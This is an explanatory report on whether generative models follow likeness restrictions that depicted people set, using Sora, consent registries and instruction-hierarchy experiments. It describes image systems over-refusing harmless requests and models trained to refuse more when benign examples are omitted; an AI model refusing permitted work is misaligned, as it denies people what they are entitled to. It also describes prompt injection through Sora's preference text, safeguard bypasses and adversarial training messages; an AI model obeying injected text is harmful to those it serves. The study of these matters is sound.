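# Do generative models follow the usage restrictions that affected people set?

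## What a personal usage restriction asks of a generative model

A generative model is a program, trained on a very large collection of existing material, that produces new text, images, sound or video on request. Many can reproduce a person's face or voice from a few photographs or recordings, and some companies that offer them let people set conditions on how others use their likeness. A personal usage restriction is such a condition, written in ordinary language. When OpenAI added a setting for them to its video app Sora in October 2025, the app's head, Bill Peebles, gave the example "don't put me in videos that involve political commentary", according to 9to5Mac's *When people create Sora deepfakes of you, you can now set limits*.

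Sora closed in April 2026, but other services offer something similar. Li's *Rent your face for AI dramas?* (2026) reports on Chinese platforms where people rent out their faces for AI-made short dramas, setting a price and naming the types of content they agree to appear in. The Next Web's *Actress Cate Blanchett launches a free registry tool* (2026) describes the Human Consent Registry, a website where people can allow, prohibit or set terms for AI uses of their name, face and voice. Whether the resulting videos comply with these restrictions is a separate question, and even defining compliance takes some explanation.

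### The person who sets the rule does not write the prompt

A personal usage restriction involves three parties. The affected person is the one the output depicts, voices or describes. The requester writes the prompt, the text describing what the model should make. The operator runs the service, stores the affected person's restrictions and decides how to enforce them.

Most instructions to a model come from the person who will read the answer. If a chatbot ignores a request for short sentences, that person notices and asks again. A personal usage restriction lacks this feedback because the output goes to the requester, who may not know about the restriction or may want to get around it.

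Anthropic's and OpenAI's published rules for their models do not include affected people among those who can give the model instructions. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, uses the word "principals" for those whose instructions the model should give weight to: Anthropic, operators and users. The model should consider third parties' interests but takes no instructions from them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) names OpenAI, developers and users as sources of instructions. Restrictions set by affected people therefore bind the model only if the operator adopts them and passes them on with its own authority. Even then, a restriction may conflict with the prompt, in which case the instruction hierarchy (the order of priority that models learn for conflicting instructions) applies.

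Whether the affected person ever sees the output depends on the service. According to OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), people could see and delete every Sora video that used their stored likeness, including other users' drafts. But according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), by March 2026 Sora also accepted photographs of family and friends if the requester attested that the people in them consented. Someone in such a photograph might have no account, and so nowhere to write a rule and no way to find the video. *Beloved Afterlives* (2026), a study of products that turn loved ones, many of them dead, into a lasting AI presence, describes a similar gap in which the account holder may get private controls that the represented person and the relatives never see.

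### Permission to use a face, and limits on what it does

An operator can use access control, the technique behind shared folders and private accounts, to restrict who may use a likeness. The service keeps a list of permitted accounts, checks each requester against it, and deletes an entry to revoke permission. This check doesn't depend on what the video shows and, barring bugs, is always correct.

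Limits on content can't be checked against such a list, so a person or program has to look at the output, or guess from the prompt, and judge what it depicts, says or implies. The journalist Katie Notopoulos opened her Sora likeness to everyone and found that a stranger had made a video in which she appeared pregnant, on a profile full of such videos. The stranger had permission, so access control had worked as designed. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Sora might have a 'pervert' problem on its hands*, thought the problem looked intractable because fetishes are so varied that it is hard to imagine a classifier (a program that sorts content into categories) catching them all. This is his impression, not a test result. A written rule such as "never show me pregnant" would at least give a classifier something definite to look for, but it would help only people who had thought of it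 in advance.

People who set a restriction often won't have anticipated every use it needs to cover. *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) gives the case of a voice actor who agrees to the use of recordings for audiobook narration. A model trained on those recordings could then make the voice endorse a politician or deliver hate speech. The paper argues that consent at the outset is never fully informed, because nobody can foresee every output that their data makes possible. Operators can help by offering ready-made limits. For example, Sora's optional stricter setting restricted major changes to a person's appearance and embarrassing situations. But deciding what counts as "embarrassing" takes as much judgment as applying any restriction people might write themselves.

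### Ana's four rules

Ana, a fictional person, moved abroad a year ago to teach Spanish. She has let her colleagues use her likeness in a video app and has written four rules for its use, each of a different type.

| Ana's rule | Type | A clear violation | A harder case |
|---|---|---|---|
| No political commentary | Forbidden topic | She endorses a candidate | She complains that the buses are always late |
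| Never show me holding alcohol | Forbidden object | She has a beer bottle in her hand | She has a wine glass with something red in it |
| I always wear glasses | Required attribute | She faces the camera without them | She is swimming |
| Comedy is fine if it doesn't mock my accent | Conditional permission | A sketch whose only joke is how she says "beach" | She tells that joke about herself |

The object rule is the narrowest because it depends only on whether an object, such as a bottle, is in the person's hand. In a video, showing it for one second is enough to break the rule. A rule about a topic covers more because a topic has no fixed appearance. Political commentary can be a speech, a slogan on a T-shirt, or a particular person's face on a dartboard.

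Unlike the prohibitions, the glasses rule requires the operator to add something to the request. If a requester mentions neither politics nor glasses, the video will usually contain no politics, but it may well show Ana without her glasses. OpenAI gave an example of this type of rule when it launched Sora, saying that a user could ask that their character always wear a fedora.

Applying Ana's comedy rule requires judging whether a clip is comedy and whether it mocks her accent. The rule also permits comedy that doesn't mock her accent, so an operator who blocks every comic video of her disregards what she wrote without breaking any of her prohibitions. Read literally, the rule doesn't cover a serious drama in which somebody sneers at her accent, though she would presumably dislike that just as much.

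### What reaches the model

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces more tokens in reply. A product built on such a model usually adds a system message before the requester's prompt. This message contains the operator's instructions for the whole conversation, and the requester normally can't see it. (OpenAI uses the name "system message" only for its own messages and calls the equivalent from an outside company a developer message.) The system message is the obvious place for Ana's rules.

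The context window is the number of tokens a model can take in at once, and a rule that is no longer in it has no effect. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's description of how its models should behave, ChatGPT shortens conversations that grow too long, prioritizing the newest and most relevant material, and users may not know which parts remain.

Image and video models start from text too. In the usual design, a text encoder converts the prompt into lists of numbers. A second component starts with random noise and removes it step by step, using the numbers at each step to move toward a picture that fits the prompt. Many of these models have a single text input, with no separate place for standing instructions. In some products, a language model rewrites the request before the image model gets it. In *OVERT*, a study of image models that refuse harmless requests, Cheng,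 Huang and colleagues (2025) had to add a line to their prompts to prevent this rewriting in OpenAI's DALL-E 3. In such a product, Ana's rules can be in the language model's context and never reach the model that draws her.

### Seven places where compliance can fail

Ben, a colleague with permission to use Ana's likeness, asks for a video of her doing stand-up about her first year abroad, at a rooftop party on the night the mayor loses the election. All four rules apply to this request.

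1. The service has to recognise that Ana is involved. This is trivial if Ben picks her stored likeness from a menu, and hard if he uploads a holiday photo or types "the new Spanish teacher".
2. It has to retrieve her rules, in their current version. She may have added the one about alcohol this morning.
3. It has to pass them to the model in a form that carries authority. Under the *Model Spec*, quoted text has none unless a higher-ranking instruction grants it, so a model could treat rules pasted in with Ana's profile as mere information about her. (That is the October 2025 text. OpenAI revised it in August 2026, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mention no change on this point.)
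4. The model has to interpret the rules. Is it political commentary if the mayor's defeat is only the occasion for the party? *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses a similar problem in a rubric that OpenAI wrote for detecting political bias. Different political traditions understand a term such as "legitimate viewpoints" differently, and a model that applies the rubric must settle on one reading.
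5. The model has to generate a video that fits its own interpretation. It may still put a champagne flute in Ana's hand, because the parties in its training material are full of them.
6. The service has to check the result. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes one set of filters for prompts and another for finished videos, which covers frames and transcripts of the sound. Those filters enforced OpenAI's policies. To enforce Ana's, a filter needs her rules as well.
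7. It has to apply the rules again whenever Ben edits. He asks for softer light on her face and the glasses disappear, or the conversation outgrows the context window and takes the rules with it.

Small failure rates add up along this path. If each of the first five steps worked 98 times in 100, independently of the others, about one request in ten would reach the output check with an error. Experimenters who type the rule straight into the prompt skip the first three steps, so their results can overstate how well a whole service follows the rule.

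*Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design that checks a request against consent conditions before anything is generated. One program extracts the people and works that a prompt refers to, and a second looks up their consent conditions in a registry and compares the request with them. The paper's example is a request for the song "Rolling in the Deep" in the voice of the musician Grimes. Her registry entry permits the use of her voice with the requester's own material, but this song is somebody else's, so the service declines and guides the requester toward a version that she allows.

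Under this design, anyone missing from the registry is off limits, so a lost entry leads to a needless refusal rather than the violation that a lost rule would cause in a service that allows everything by default. A comparison with the prompt can't catch the champagne, because Ben never mentioned any. Hutiri and colleagues concede that nobody has yet established how accurate such verification can be.

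### A verdict for each rule

With these pieces in place, compliance has a fairly exact definition. Let r be a rule, x the request (including earlier turns and uploaded files) and y the output. A judge, who may be a person or a program, considers all three and returns a verdict:

J(r, x, y) ∈ {satisfied, violated, unclear}

The formula includes the request because it can change the verdict. If a video shows Ana raising a glass of something red, the drink is probably wine if Ben asked for a vineyard tour and probably juice if he asked for breakfast. Each video of Ana gets four verdicts, one for each rule.

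The third value, "unclear", matters because it keeps the swimming scene from counting as a success or a failure by accident. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) found that when both yes and no are reasonable answers, people and models resolve the forced choice in different ways, which distorts any comparison between them. When they chose among five commercial models as judges of toxic comments, the model picked by the standard method did 34 percent worse than the one picked by a method that allows for such cases. Their remedy is to add a "Maybe" option, which serves the same purpose as "unclear" in Ana's rules.

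### Why refusing everything does not count

A service could satisfy all of Ana's prohibitions by refusing every request that involves her. This would satisfy even the glasses rule, because there would be no video to break it. A claim that a service reliably follows her rules therefore has to cover both a low violation rate, which is the share of outputs that break a rule in force, and little over-blocking, which means refusing or altering requests that the rules allow. Over-blocking matters to Ana too, because she agreed to comedy. On the Chinese platforms that Li describes, where an ordinary face can bring in about 100 yuan (15 dollars) for a short video, a wrongful refusal also costs the affected person money.

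In practice, systems that make fewer of one error tend to make more of the other. Cheng and colleagues gave five image systems 1,800 harmless prompts that looked suspicious and 1,785 harmful ones. Systems that were safer on the harmful prompts tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.898, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. DALL-E 3 refused 88 percent of the harmless prompts about private individuals, the category nearest to Ana's case, through ChatGPT, but 7.5 percent through the interface for programmers. The image model was nominally the same, so most of that difference probably came from the software around it.

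OpenAI published both kinds of figure for Sora 2, from tests with prompts written to defeat the filters. For political persuasion, the filters scored 95.52 percent at stopping videos that broke company policy and 98.67 percent at letting acceptable ones through. Those scores are decent, but they are a poor guide to how well the filters would enforce Ana's restriction, because she has forbidden ordinary political talk, which a filter that works well for OpenAI lets through.

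A low violation rate should also be compared with the baseline rate, which is how often the forbidden content appears when no rule is in force. If Ana's colleagues mostly ask for videos of her on a skateboard, hardly any will contain politics, whether or not the service reads her rules. The comparison shows how much of the apparent compliance would have happened without the rules.

### Whether the law stands behind the rule

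A model can comply with a restriction in this sense whether or not the restriction has legal force. The right of publicity lets people control the commercial use of their name, image, voice and likeness, and 35 US states recognised it by 2020, as Rijo writes in *Explaining right of publicity* (2026). If Ben shows his rooftop video to three friends for free, that right may well not cover it, but the video still breaks Ana's rule if she is holding champagne. A court seems unlikely to enforce that rule, but a model can follow it as well as any other. Similarly, The Next Web points out that the Human Consent Registry cannot yet compel anyone to honour an entry, and AI companies can choose not to check it.

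## Reports from services that let people set limits

OpenAI's video app Sora, which ran for just under seven months, let people write restrictions in their own words. Outsiders know about those restrictions mostly from OpenAI's announcements and from a few users who experimented with them or came across unwelcome videos of themselves.

### Sora from launch to closure

Sora opened to invited users in the United States and Canada on 30 September 2025. Anyone who wanted to appear in its videos first made a short recording of their face and voice, according to OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025). They also had to read out a sequence of numbers, which let OpenAI confirm that they had opted in (Willison, 2025). OpenAI called the resulting likeness a "cameo". Its owner, the affected person here, decided who else could put it in a video: nobody, people they had approved, mutual followers or everyone.

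At first, owners had little control over what their cameos did in videos. They could type preferences for how the cameo looked or behaved, such as a fedora, but *Sora provides better control over videos featuring your AI self* describes the other controls as "pretty much a yes or no" for each group. Users promptly made videos of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, stealing, rapping and grilling a dead Pikachu. 9to5Mac reports that other people could find their cameos expressing political views opposite to their own.

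Peebles announced the written restrictions the weekend after the launch, in response to what The Decoder's *OpenAI brings more control to Sora* describes as criticism over abusive deepfakes. The new setting sat in the same menu as the preferences, and owners could now both forbid things and require them. Besides political commentary, Peebles gave the example of a word that the cameo must never say. His colleague Thomas Dimson's example of a preference was a cap reading "#1 Ketchup Fan" in every video.

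*Sora provides better control over videos featuring your AI self* reports that Peebles also promised OpenAI would "hillclimb on making restrictions even more robust". In machine learning, hillclimbing means repeatedly making a change, measuring the result, and keeping the change if the score went up. If Peebles meant the term literally, OpenAI had a score for how well Sora followed restrictions, or planned to build one, but Peebles may have just meant "improve".

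OpenAI later renamed cameos "characters". Cameo, a company that sells personalised videos, had sued over the name, and in February 2026 a judge barred OpenAI from using it while the case continued, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Blocked From Using 'Cameo' Name in Sora Trademark Lawsuit* (2026). OpenAI's launch posts are still dated September 2025 but now use the new name, so the company has edited them since. They are therefore slightly unreliable evidence of what the app offered at launch.

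By the time OpenAI published *Characters*, an undated product page, owners could write "custom instructions" that mixed prohibitions with requirements, such as excluding violent or political content and always including a felt hat. The page also describes the optional stricter setting, Strict mode, which was meant to limit embarrassing scenes and changes to a person's appearance. It was also meant to keep core parts of their identity, such as religion and gender presentation, broadly consistent without the owner having to add restrictions by hand.

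Strict mode probably made OpenAI's job easier too. Its limits were the same for everyone who turned it on, so the company could train and test filters for them, which is hardly possible for every sentence that every owner might type. But it tightened the guardrails for users whom the owner didn't follow. If Ana follows Ben, Strict mode might have done nothing about his rooftop video. (The same page promises control "no matter who's using your character", which is hard to square with this.)

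OpenAI published its last overview of Sora's safety measures on 23 March 2026 and announced the next day that it would discontinue the app. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* reports that OpenAI gave reasons related to focus and scarce computing power, not likenesses, and that downloads had fallen 45 percent by January. The app and website closed on 26 April. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 24 September as the closing date for the interface that let other companies' software use the model.

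### A preference that changed other people's videos

The most informative public test of Sora's written settings happened before the restrictions existed. On 3 October 2025, Willison described experiments with the preferences box by a user named Theo Browne. Browne wrote there that every character speaks Spanish and knows no English, and in a second test that everyone except him should be under three feet tall. Videos with his cameo matched both instructions.

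Willison inferred that Sora appeared to join the preference text and the video prompt end to end. He called this prompt injection, where one party's text ends up among a model's instructions and changes what the model does for someone else.

Suppose that OpenAI handled restrictions in the same way, and that Ben asks for a video of Ana toasting the election result with champagne. The model would receive something like this: "Ana toasts the election result with champagne. No political commentary. Never show Ana holding alcohol." Nothing in the prompt would show that the first sentence came from Ben and the others from Ana, or that her rules should override his request. Researchers have tested how language models handle conflicts between labelled sources, but this prompt would have no labels. Ana's rule would also add the word "alcohol" to the prompt, which may not help keep alcohol out of the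 video.

Joining the texts also gives the affected person power over the requester's video. A colleague who picked Browne's cameo for an English sketch would have got a Spanish one, perhaps without knowing why. The height rule also changed the bodies of everyone else in the scene, who might be real people with cameos and preferences of their own. If Browne and a friend had both written that rule and appeared together, a literal reading would have made both of them less than three feet tall. A sensible design would let a preference affect only its owner, and would check prohibitions separately after the video is generated.

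Browne and Willison inferred all of this from Sora's outputs, since neither had seen its code. The videos would have been much the same if a language model had rewritten the preference and the request into one new prompt. In both of his sentences, Browne also asked for something to appear. The videos show that the text reached the model and strongly affected it, but a model that readily adds Spanish may still be bad at leaving out politics.

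OpenAI might also have enforced the restrictions differently when it added them a day or two later. The Sora 2 system card describes a monitor that examined finished videos, using a model OpenAI had trained to reason about its content policies. In principle, such a monitor could apply Ana's sentence as one more policy. OpenAI did not describe this use in the system card, which came out before the restrictions, or in its March 2026 overview. The later product page put prohibitions and felt hats under one heading, which is consistent with both going into the prompt but hardly proves it.

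### A use that few people would think to forbid

Katie Notopoulos's case exposed a different weakness. The stranger who made her appear pregnant was producing fetish content, but the genre doesn't depend on nudity, the most obvious thing for a sexual-content filter to detect. In OpenAI's own tests, the filters stopped 98.4 percent of the nude or sexual videos that used a real person's likeness. Filters with that result could still let through a video of a fully dressed pregnant woman, because nothing about her is obviously sexual.

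The consumer group Public Citizen presented this as a wider pattern. Its letter to Altman, *Urgent Demand for the Immediate Withdrawal of Sora 2 Video Generation Model* (2025), lists pregnancy, body inflation and giant women among the themes of videos made from real women's cameos. Fortune (2025) later quoted J.B. Branch, who wrote the letter, on fetish content that gets past the app's restrictions.

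These reports are less independent than they look. The letter's footnotes for this passage lead back mainly to Notopoulos's own article in Business Insider, which Willison also quotes. Notopoulos found a whole profile of such videos, which is solid evidence, but counting each report separately would mean counting much of the same evidence several times.

The stranger's profile revealed their intent. Suppose somebody asks for a video of Ana, visibly pregnant, choosing curtains. The request is sweet if it comes from a friend who has just heard her news, but it suggests a sexual interest if it comes from an account that makes only videos of pregnant women. The prompt and the video could be identical in both cases, so a judge who sees only the rule, the request and the output can't tell them apart. To apply a broad rule such as "nothing sexual", the judge would need to know what else the requester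 has been making, and an operator that checked would be monitoring its users more closely than some of them would like.

A narrow rule against pregnancy avoids this problem, but Notopoulos would have needed further rules against inflation and giants. Interviews and surveys of Sora users give a better idea of which uses people foresee, but presumably few would have thought of these first. Strict mode was more promising. Pregnancy is arguably a major change to someone's appearance, so the setting might have blocked the video even if nobody had predicted it, but it might also have blocked a harmless clip of the same person at eighty. OpenAI's March 2026 overview did not include figures on how well strict mode worked.

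The stranger's video broke none of Notopoulos's restrictions, unless she had written a rule about pregnancy. So she would have appeared on that profile even if Sora's violation rate had been zero.

Other users tried to bypass existing protections. Public Citizen cites researchers who got past Sora's safeguards against impersonation within a day of its launch.

### Switches, registries and rented faces

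Other services offer other ways to set limits, most of them coarser than a written sentence.

| Service | What a person can express | What would make a generator comply |
|---|---|---|
| Sora, custom instructions | Anything they can put in words | OpenAI's software, by a method it did not explain |
| Sora, Strict mode | On or off, for limits that OpenAI wrote | OpenAI's guardrails |
| Meta's Muse Image, tagging feature | Yes or no, with yes as the default | Meta's software, which has to check the account's setting |
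| Human Consent Registry | Allowed, allowed with terms, or prohibited | Nothing, unless the AI company chooses to check |
| Chinese face-licensing platforms | A price and the types of content they accept | Probably the customer's agreement with the platform |

Meta launched Muse Image, an image model built into its chatbot, on 7 July 2026. One feature let users tag any adult's public Instagram account and put that person in a picture. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* reports that account holders had to opt out to prevent this, and that Meta did not notify them when somebody made an image of them. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA urged its members to opt out, and Meta withdrew the feature on 10 July. Bueno Rebolledo and Dey's *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash* quotes a company statement saying that Meta's intent had been "to give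 people control" and that the feature had "missed the mark".

An opt-out is easy to enforce because it is a form of access control, but it lets a person express very little. Ana could not have allowed comedy and refused politics, so to guard against a political image she would have had to refuse everything or rely on Meta's policies against violent, sexual and defamatory images. Because Meta sent no notices, people who had opted out would have had trouble finding out whether the setting worked. Axios reports that the talent agency CAA asked for consent first, then the ability for artists to restrict and monitor how others use their likeness, which is closer to Sora's approach.

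The Human Consent Registry comes from the nonprofit RSL Media, which builds on Really Simple Licensing, a format that lets websites state their terms of use in a form software can read. The format is mainly for declaring terms, and the RSL Standard leaves the protocols for authorisation and encryption optional. RSL Media applies the idea to people, with a standard that covers a person's identity wherever it appears rather than the content at one web address, as the law firm Venable explains in *A New Framework for AI Permissions in Entertainment* (2026). heise online's *Hollywood heavyweights support new rights standard for AI systems* lists training, generation and imitation among the uses that people can permit or prohibit, and notes that in May the specification was public but not yet final.

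People register by verifying who they are and choosing one of the three levels, which the registry translates into a machine-readable signal, according to Computer Weekly's *Free utility tool stipulates how AI uses human name, image, likeness*. At the public launch in June, the choice covered identity, meaning name, image, voice, movement and similar attributes. Creative works, characters and trademarks were to follow. Gizmodo reports that the tool is open to people in the United States and the European Union.

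Ana's four rules fit neither "allowed" nor "prohibited", so she would have to choose "allowed with terms". RSL Media's chief executive, Nikki Hexum, told Computer Weekly that a person should be able to say what they allow, what they don't, and how to reach them safely "if you need to ask". Asking would suit a film studio that has a legal department and can wait a few weeks. Ben wants his video before lunch, so a generator that has to email Ana about each request will in practice either refuse him or go ahead without her answer.

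Venable points out that registration provides documented proof of what a person consented to, which could support a claim under existing law. Registration does not create a new ground to sue. The NO FAKES Act, a bill that the US Congress had not passed by June 2026, would create a federal right over a person's voice and likeness. If it passed, a company's failure to check the registry might count as evidence that the company knowingly disregarded that right.

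In the meantime, the registry depends on companies' goodwill and concern for their reputations. Venable expects responsible AI companies to query it voluntarily, and Hexum, in AI Magazine's *RSL Media Launches, Centering Human Consent in the AI Era*, spoke of terms that "responsible companies can honor". This may well work for large companies that make films with famous actors, but it seems less likely to work for the operators of cheap face-swapping apps.

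RSL Media's registry holds only what people have declared, so it doesn't protect someone who has never heard of it. The design by Hutiri and colleagues, by contrast, protects anyone missing from the registry by default. Venable also warns that companies controlling distribution could make broad AI permissions a condition of employment. The registry would then show "allowed" for an actor who would have preferred "prohibited", and a generator that followed the entry would be following the employer's wishes rather than the actor's.

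On the Chinese platforms that Li describes, people list the content they accept, and anything else is presumably forbidden. This has an advantage over Sora's restrictions, because nobody has to foresee the pregnancy videos to rule them out. It also suits the business, since a studio renting a face for a period drama knows roughly what it will make, whereas Ana's colleagues want to be able to ask for anything that comes to mind. But the list is addressed to the customer, so if a studio uses the rented face in an ordinary video model, the model never receives the list and compliance depends on the studio.

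### Failures without a total

One well-documented failure disproves a claim that a service always follows its rules, and it often shows where the problem lies. Browne's test pointed to the step at which a person's text reaches the model, while Notopoulos's case pointed to an earlier step, the writing of the rule. Reports like these are a good starting point for experimenters deciding what to test.

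These reports can't show how often restrictions fail, because that requires knowing how many requests the restrictions applied to. Suppose journalists had found ten videos that broke their owners' written restrictions. If restrictions applied to 20 requests, the service failed half the time. If they applied to 100,000, it failed once in 10,000. The actual number of such requests was probably large, since Axios notes that Sora reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT did, but download counts don't show how many owners wrote restrictions or how many requests involved them.

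The failures that become public are also unlikely to be representative. People who had put their likeness on Sora could see every video of themselves, but they had to look, and then mind enough to tell someone. A journalist who finds a strange video of herself can publish a story about it, while a teacher would probably just delete it. When a restriction works, the video leaves out the unwanted content and there is nothing to report.

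Over-blocking is even harder to see from outside. 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2's New Guardrails* reports that about a week after launch, users were complaining of violation errors on almost everything they tried. The article ties the new guardrails to copyright infringement in Sora's first days, not to personal restrictions. If one of Ana's rules had wrongly blocked a harmless request from Ben, he could easily have mistaken the error for the problem everyone else was having, and Ana would have had no video to look at.

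A random sample of live outputs would avoid most of these problems, and OpenAI was in the best position to draw one. It stored the restrictions, received the prompts, made the videos, and could see which ones the people in them deleted or reported. OpenAI published error rates for its own policy categories in the system card, but neither the card nor its March 2026 overview gives a violation rate for personal restrictions. The company may have computed one internally, especially if Peebles meant "hillclimb" literally. OpenAI has said that it will permanently delete the data associated with people's use of Sora once any final export period ends, after which nobody will be able to calculate the rate.

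## Experiments on whose instruction wins

Experiments can supply the violation rates that reports about Sora could not. Many researchers have measured how often language models follow the right instruction when two sources give them incompatible ones. None of the experiments in this section involved anyone's likeness, but the conflict is much like the one between Ben's request for champagne in his video and Ana's rule against it.

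### Where Ana's rule ranks

OpenAI trains its models to follow an instruction hierarchy. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the order, from most to least trusted, as system, developer, user and tool. A user message is the requester's prompt, and a tool message contains what a search engine or other program returns. In OpenAI's example, a developer has told a maths tutor model not to give away answers. When a student asks for just the answer, the model should offer a hint instead.

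Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, express the hierarchy as a formula. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the set of responses that role i would accept, starting with the most trusted role. After each role, the model's remaining options are:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if at least one response is in both sets
Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, otherwise

Each role's instruction narrows the options, but the model ignores the instruction if it would leave none. Suppose the operator's message forbids showing Ana with alcohol, and Ben asks for a rooftop toast with a champagne glass in her hand. No video fits both instructions, so the model ignores Ben's. Read literally, the formula discards the rooftop as well, because it treats everything Ben wants as one set. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues, 2025) describes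 a more useful goal, rejecting only the conflicting part of a request and helping with the rest. The model would then show the rooftop toast with orange juice instead of champagne.

Affected people have no rank of their own, so Ana's rule takes the rank of whichever message the operator puts it in. It outranks Ben's prompt if it is in a system or developer message. If the operator's software pastes it into the prompt, as Sora's may have done, Ana's rule and Ben's text have equal rank. Guo and colleagues break such ties in favor of the later instruction, so the outcome would depend on whether the software puts Ana's text before or after Ben's.

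The model is least likely to follow Ana's rule if it looks the rule up while working, for example by querying a consent registry. The answer comes back as a tool message, which ranks lowest, so a model that has learned the hierarchy well should follow Ben instead. The operator can prevent this with one sentence in the system message. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) point out in *IH-BENCHMARK* that a system message can delegate authority to a tool, for instance by requiring the model to obey a permission checker. Without such an instruction, a better-trained model could ignore Ana more consistently.

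### How models learn the order

Models can learn the hierarchy through reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Guo and colleagues built each training task from an instruction in a trusted message (such as always including the word "kiwi"), a gap for a less trusted message, and a short Python program that checks the response. A second model fills the gap with a message meant to make the first model break the instruction, then revises the message based on whether it worked.

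The instructions are simple, so that a wrong response usually means the model prioritized the wrong instruction rather than made an error such as bad arithmetic. The graders are programs because a model in training can learn to exploit an AI judge's mistakes. Since a model could keep a secret by refusing everything, some tasks contain harmless requests that look forbidden, such as asking for a password that the system message describes as not confidential.

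When Guo and colleagues left out those harmless requests, the trained model resolved slightly more conflicts correctly (0.957 on average, up from 0.941). But its score for not refusing harmless requests fell from 0.950 to 0.831, and its helpfulness on safety-related conversations fell from 0.773 to 0.613. An operator that trained a model only on prohibitions like Ana's would probably see slightly fewer violations and much more over-blocking.

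With the full set of tasks, GPT-5 Mini correctly resolved 95% of system–user conflicts, up from 84%, and 95% of developer–user conflicts, up from 83%. For conflicts between system and developer, the rate stayed at 86%. The test conversations may not resemble Ben's requests, which are more careless than hostile, because they came from people who were trying to make earlier OpenAI models misbehave.

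The training lowered a score meant to reflect users' preferences from 0.46 to 0.40, and the model's win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model, from 0.71 to 0.66. Its results in science and mathematics hardly changed. These losses are modest, but a company whose chatbot competes on being pleasant to use might hesitate to accept them.

A program could check the rules in all the training tasks, but most of Ana's rules take judgment. Encouragingly, the improvement extended to rules of that kind. Guo and colleagues put a written safety policy in the system message, and the training reduced unsafe responses from 6.6 percent to 0.7 percent. A safety policy is much more like "no political commentary" than a rule about kiwis is.

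### Results from the models of 2024

The first large tests had worse results. *IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on 3,538 examples from nine tasks. In one task, the system message tells the model to extract the verbs from a text, while the user asks for a Spanish translation. Each task also has an aligned version, where the messages agree, and a reference version, where everything is in a single user message. Without these versions, a model that is bad at finding verbs would look like one that follows the wrong message.

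GPT-4o averaged 91.9 percent in the reference version, 91.0 percent when the messages agreed and 70.0 percent when they conflicted, the highest conflict score of the 13 models. The best open model, Qwen-2 72B, scored 47.8 percent on conflicts, and LLaMA-3.1 70B fell from 92.3 percent in the reference version to 14.0 percent on conflicts. On single-turn formatting rules, which are more like Ana's restrictions than verb extraction is, even GPT-4o scored only 49.5 percent.

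IHEval's scoring is a little harsh for this report's purposes, because it penalizes models for asking the user for clarification. If Ben requests champagne, asking him whether juice would do is arguably the best response.

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of incompatible rules, such as all capitals against all lowercase. They put one rule in the system message and the other in the user's message, then swapped them, which gave 1,200 prompts. The swap distinguishes a model that follows the system message from one that always writes in lowercase.

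When given one rule and no conflicting instruction, the six models complied 74.8 to 90.8 percent of the time. When instructions conflicted, they followed the system message's rule in only 9.6 to 45.8 percent of responses, depending on the model. The models seldom mentioned the conflict. Llama-70B did so most often, in a fifth of its responses. A video service that behaved like this would probably give Ben the champagne he asked for without telling him that Ana had objected.

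When one rule required certain keywords and the other forbade them, all six models tended to leave the words out, whichever rule they were supposed to obey. The same tendency might make models more likely to follow Ana's prohibitions and less likely to follow her glasses rule, though keywords are so different from glasses that the result may not carry over.

Low scores like these could mean that a model doesn't distinguish system messages from user messages, or that it does and prefers the user. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues separated these explanations by adding a control in which both instructions come through the same channel. They tested eight models on 41 pairs of rules. Putting a rule in the system message made some models follow it more often, made little difference to others, and made some follow it less often. Llama-3.1-8B obeyed the system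 message in only 10 percent of conflicts. An operator using such a model would protect Ana better by pasting her rule next to Ben's request, although under the hierarchy it belongs in the system message.

### Newer models, and which rules they follow

McCauley and colleagues at the security company HiddenLayer tested 32 model configurations on 2,688 scenarios, five times each. Overall compliance ranged from 32.9 to 97.8 percent. Compliance averaged 84.6 percent on conflicts between system and user, with GPT 5.4 at 98.3 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 at 93.1 percent. The scenarios differ from those of 2025, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the best models have clearly improved. Both models now have successors, which may do better still.

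Their results by type of rule are more useful for Ana than the overall ranking.

| Type of rule in the system message | Average compliance | Nearest of Ana's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted topics and attitudes | 93.8% | No political commentary |
| No disparaging remarks (part of the row above) | 96.4% | Comedy that doesn't mock her accent |
| Wording and format, including forbidden words | 84.5% | No alcohol; always glasses |
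| No use of any software tool | 53.2% | None |

The models followed rules about topics better than rules about wording, even though topic rules seemed the hardest to define. This may be partly because a test scenario needs a clear right answer. A scenario that tests a ban on politics will probably have the user ask about an election, rather than complain that the buses are late, which may or may not count as politics.

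Indirect requests were slightly harder. In a direct request, the user asks the model to say a forbidden word. In an indirect one, the user asks for "a couple of examples" when the word "example" is forbidden. Average compliance was 85.8 percent for direct requests and 83.1 percent for indirect ones, but Grok 4.20 dropped from 96.3 to 86.3 percent. Most of Ben's requests would be indirect, because he wants a party and alcohol would be part of it.

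The wording of the rule made a bigger difference. A plain statement of the rule achieved 78.3 percent compliance with direct requests. Adding clauses that closed loopholes and told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule raised this to 93.2 percent. Ana is unlikely to write such clauses, but an operator could add them to every user's rule automatically, with almost no effort. A third version also prescribed the exact refusal, and compliance was only 85.0 percent because a response had to satisfy both requirements to pass.

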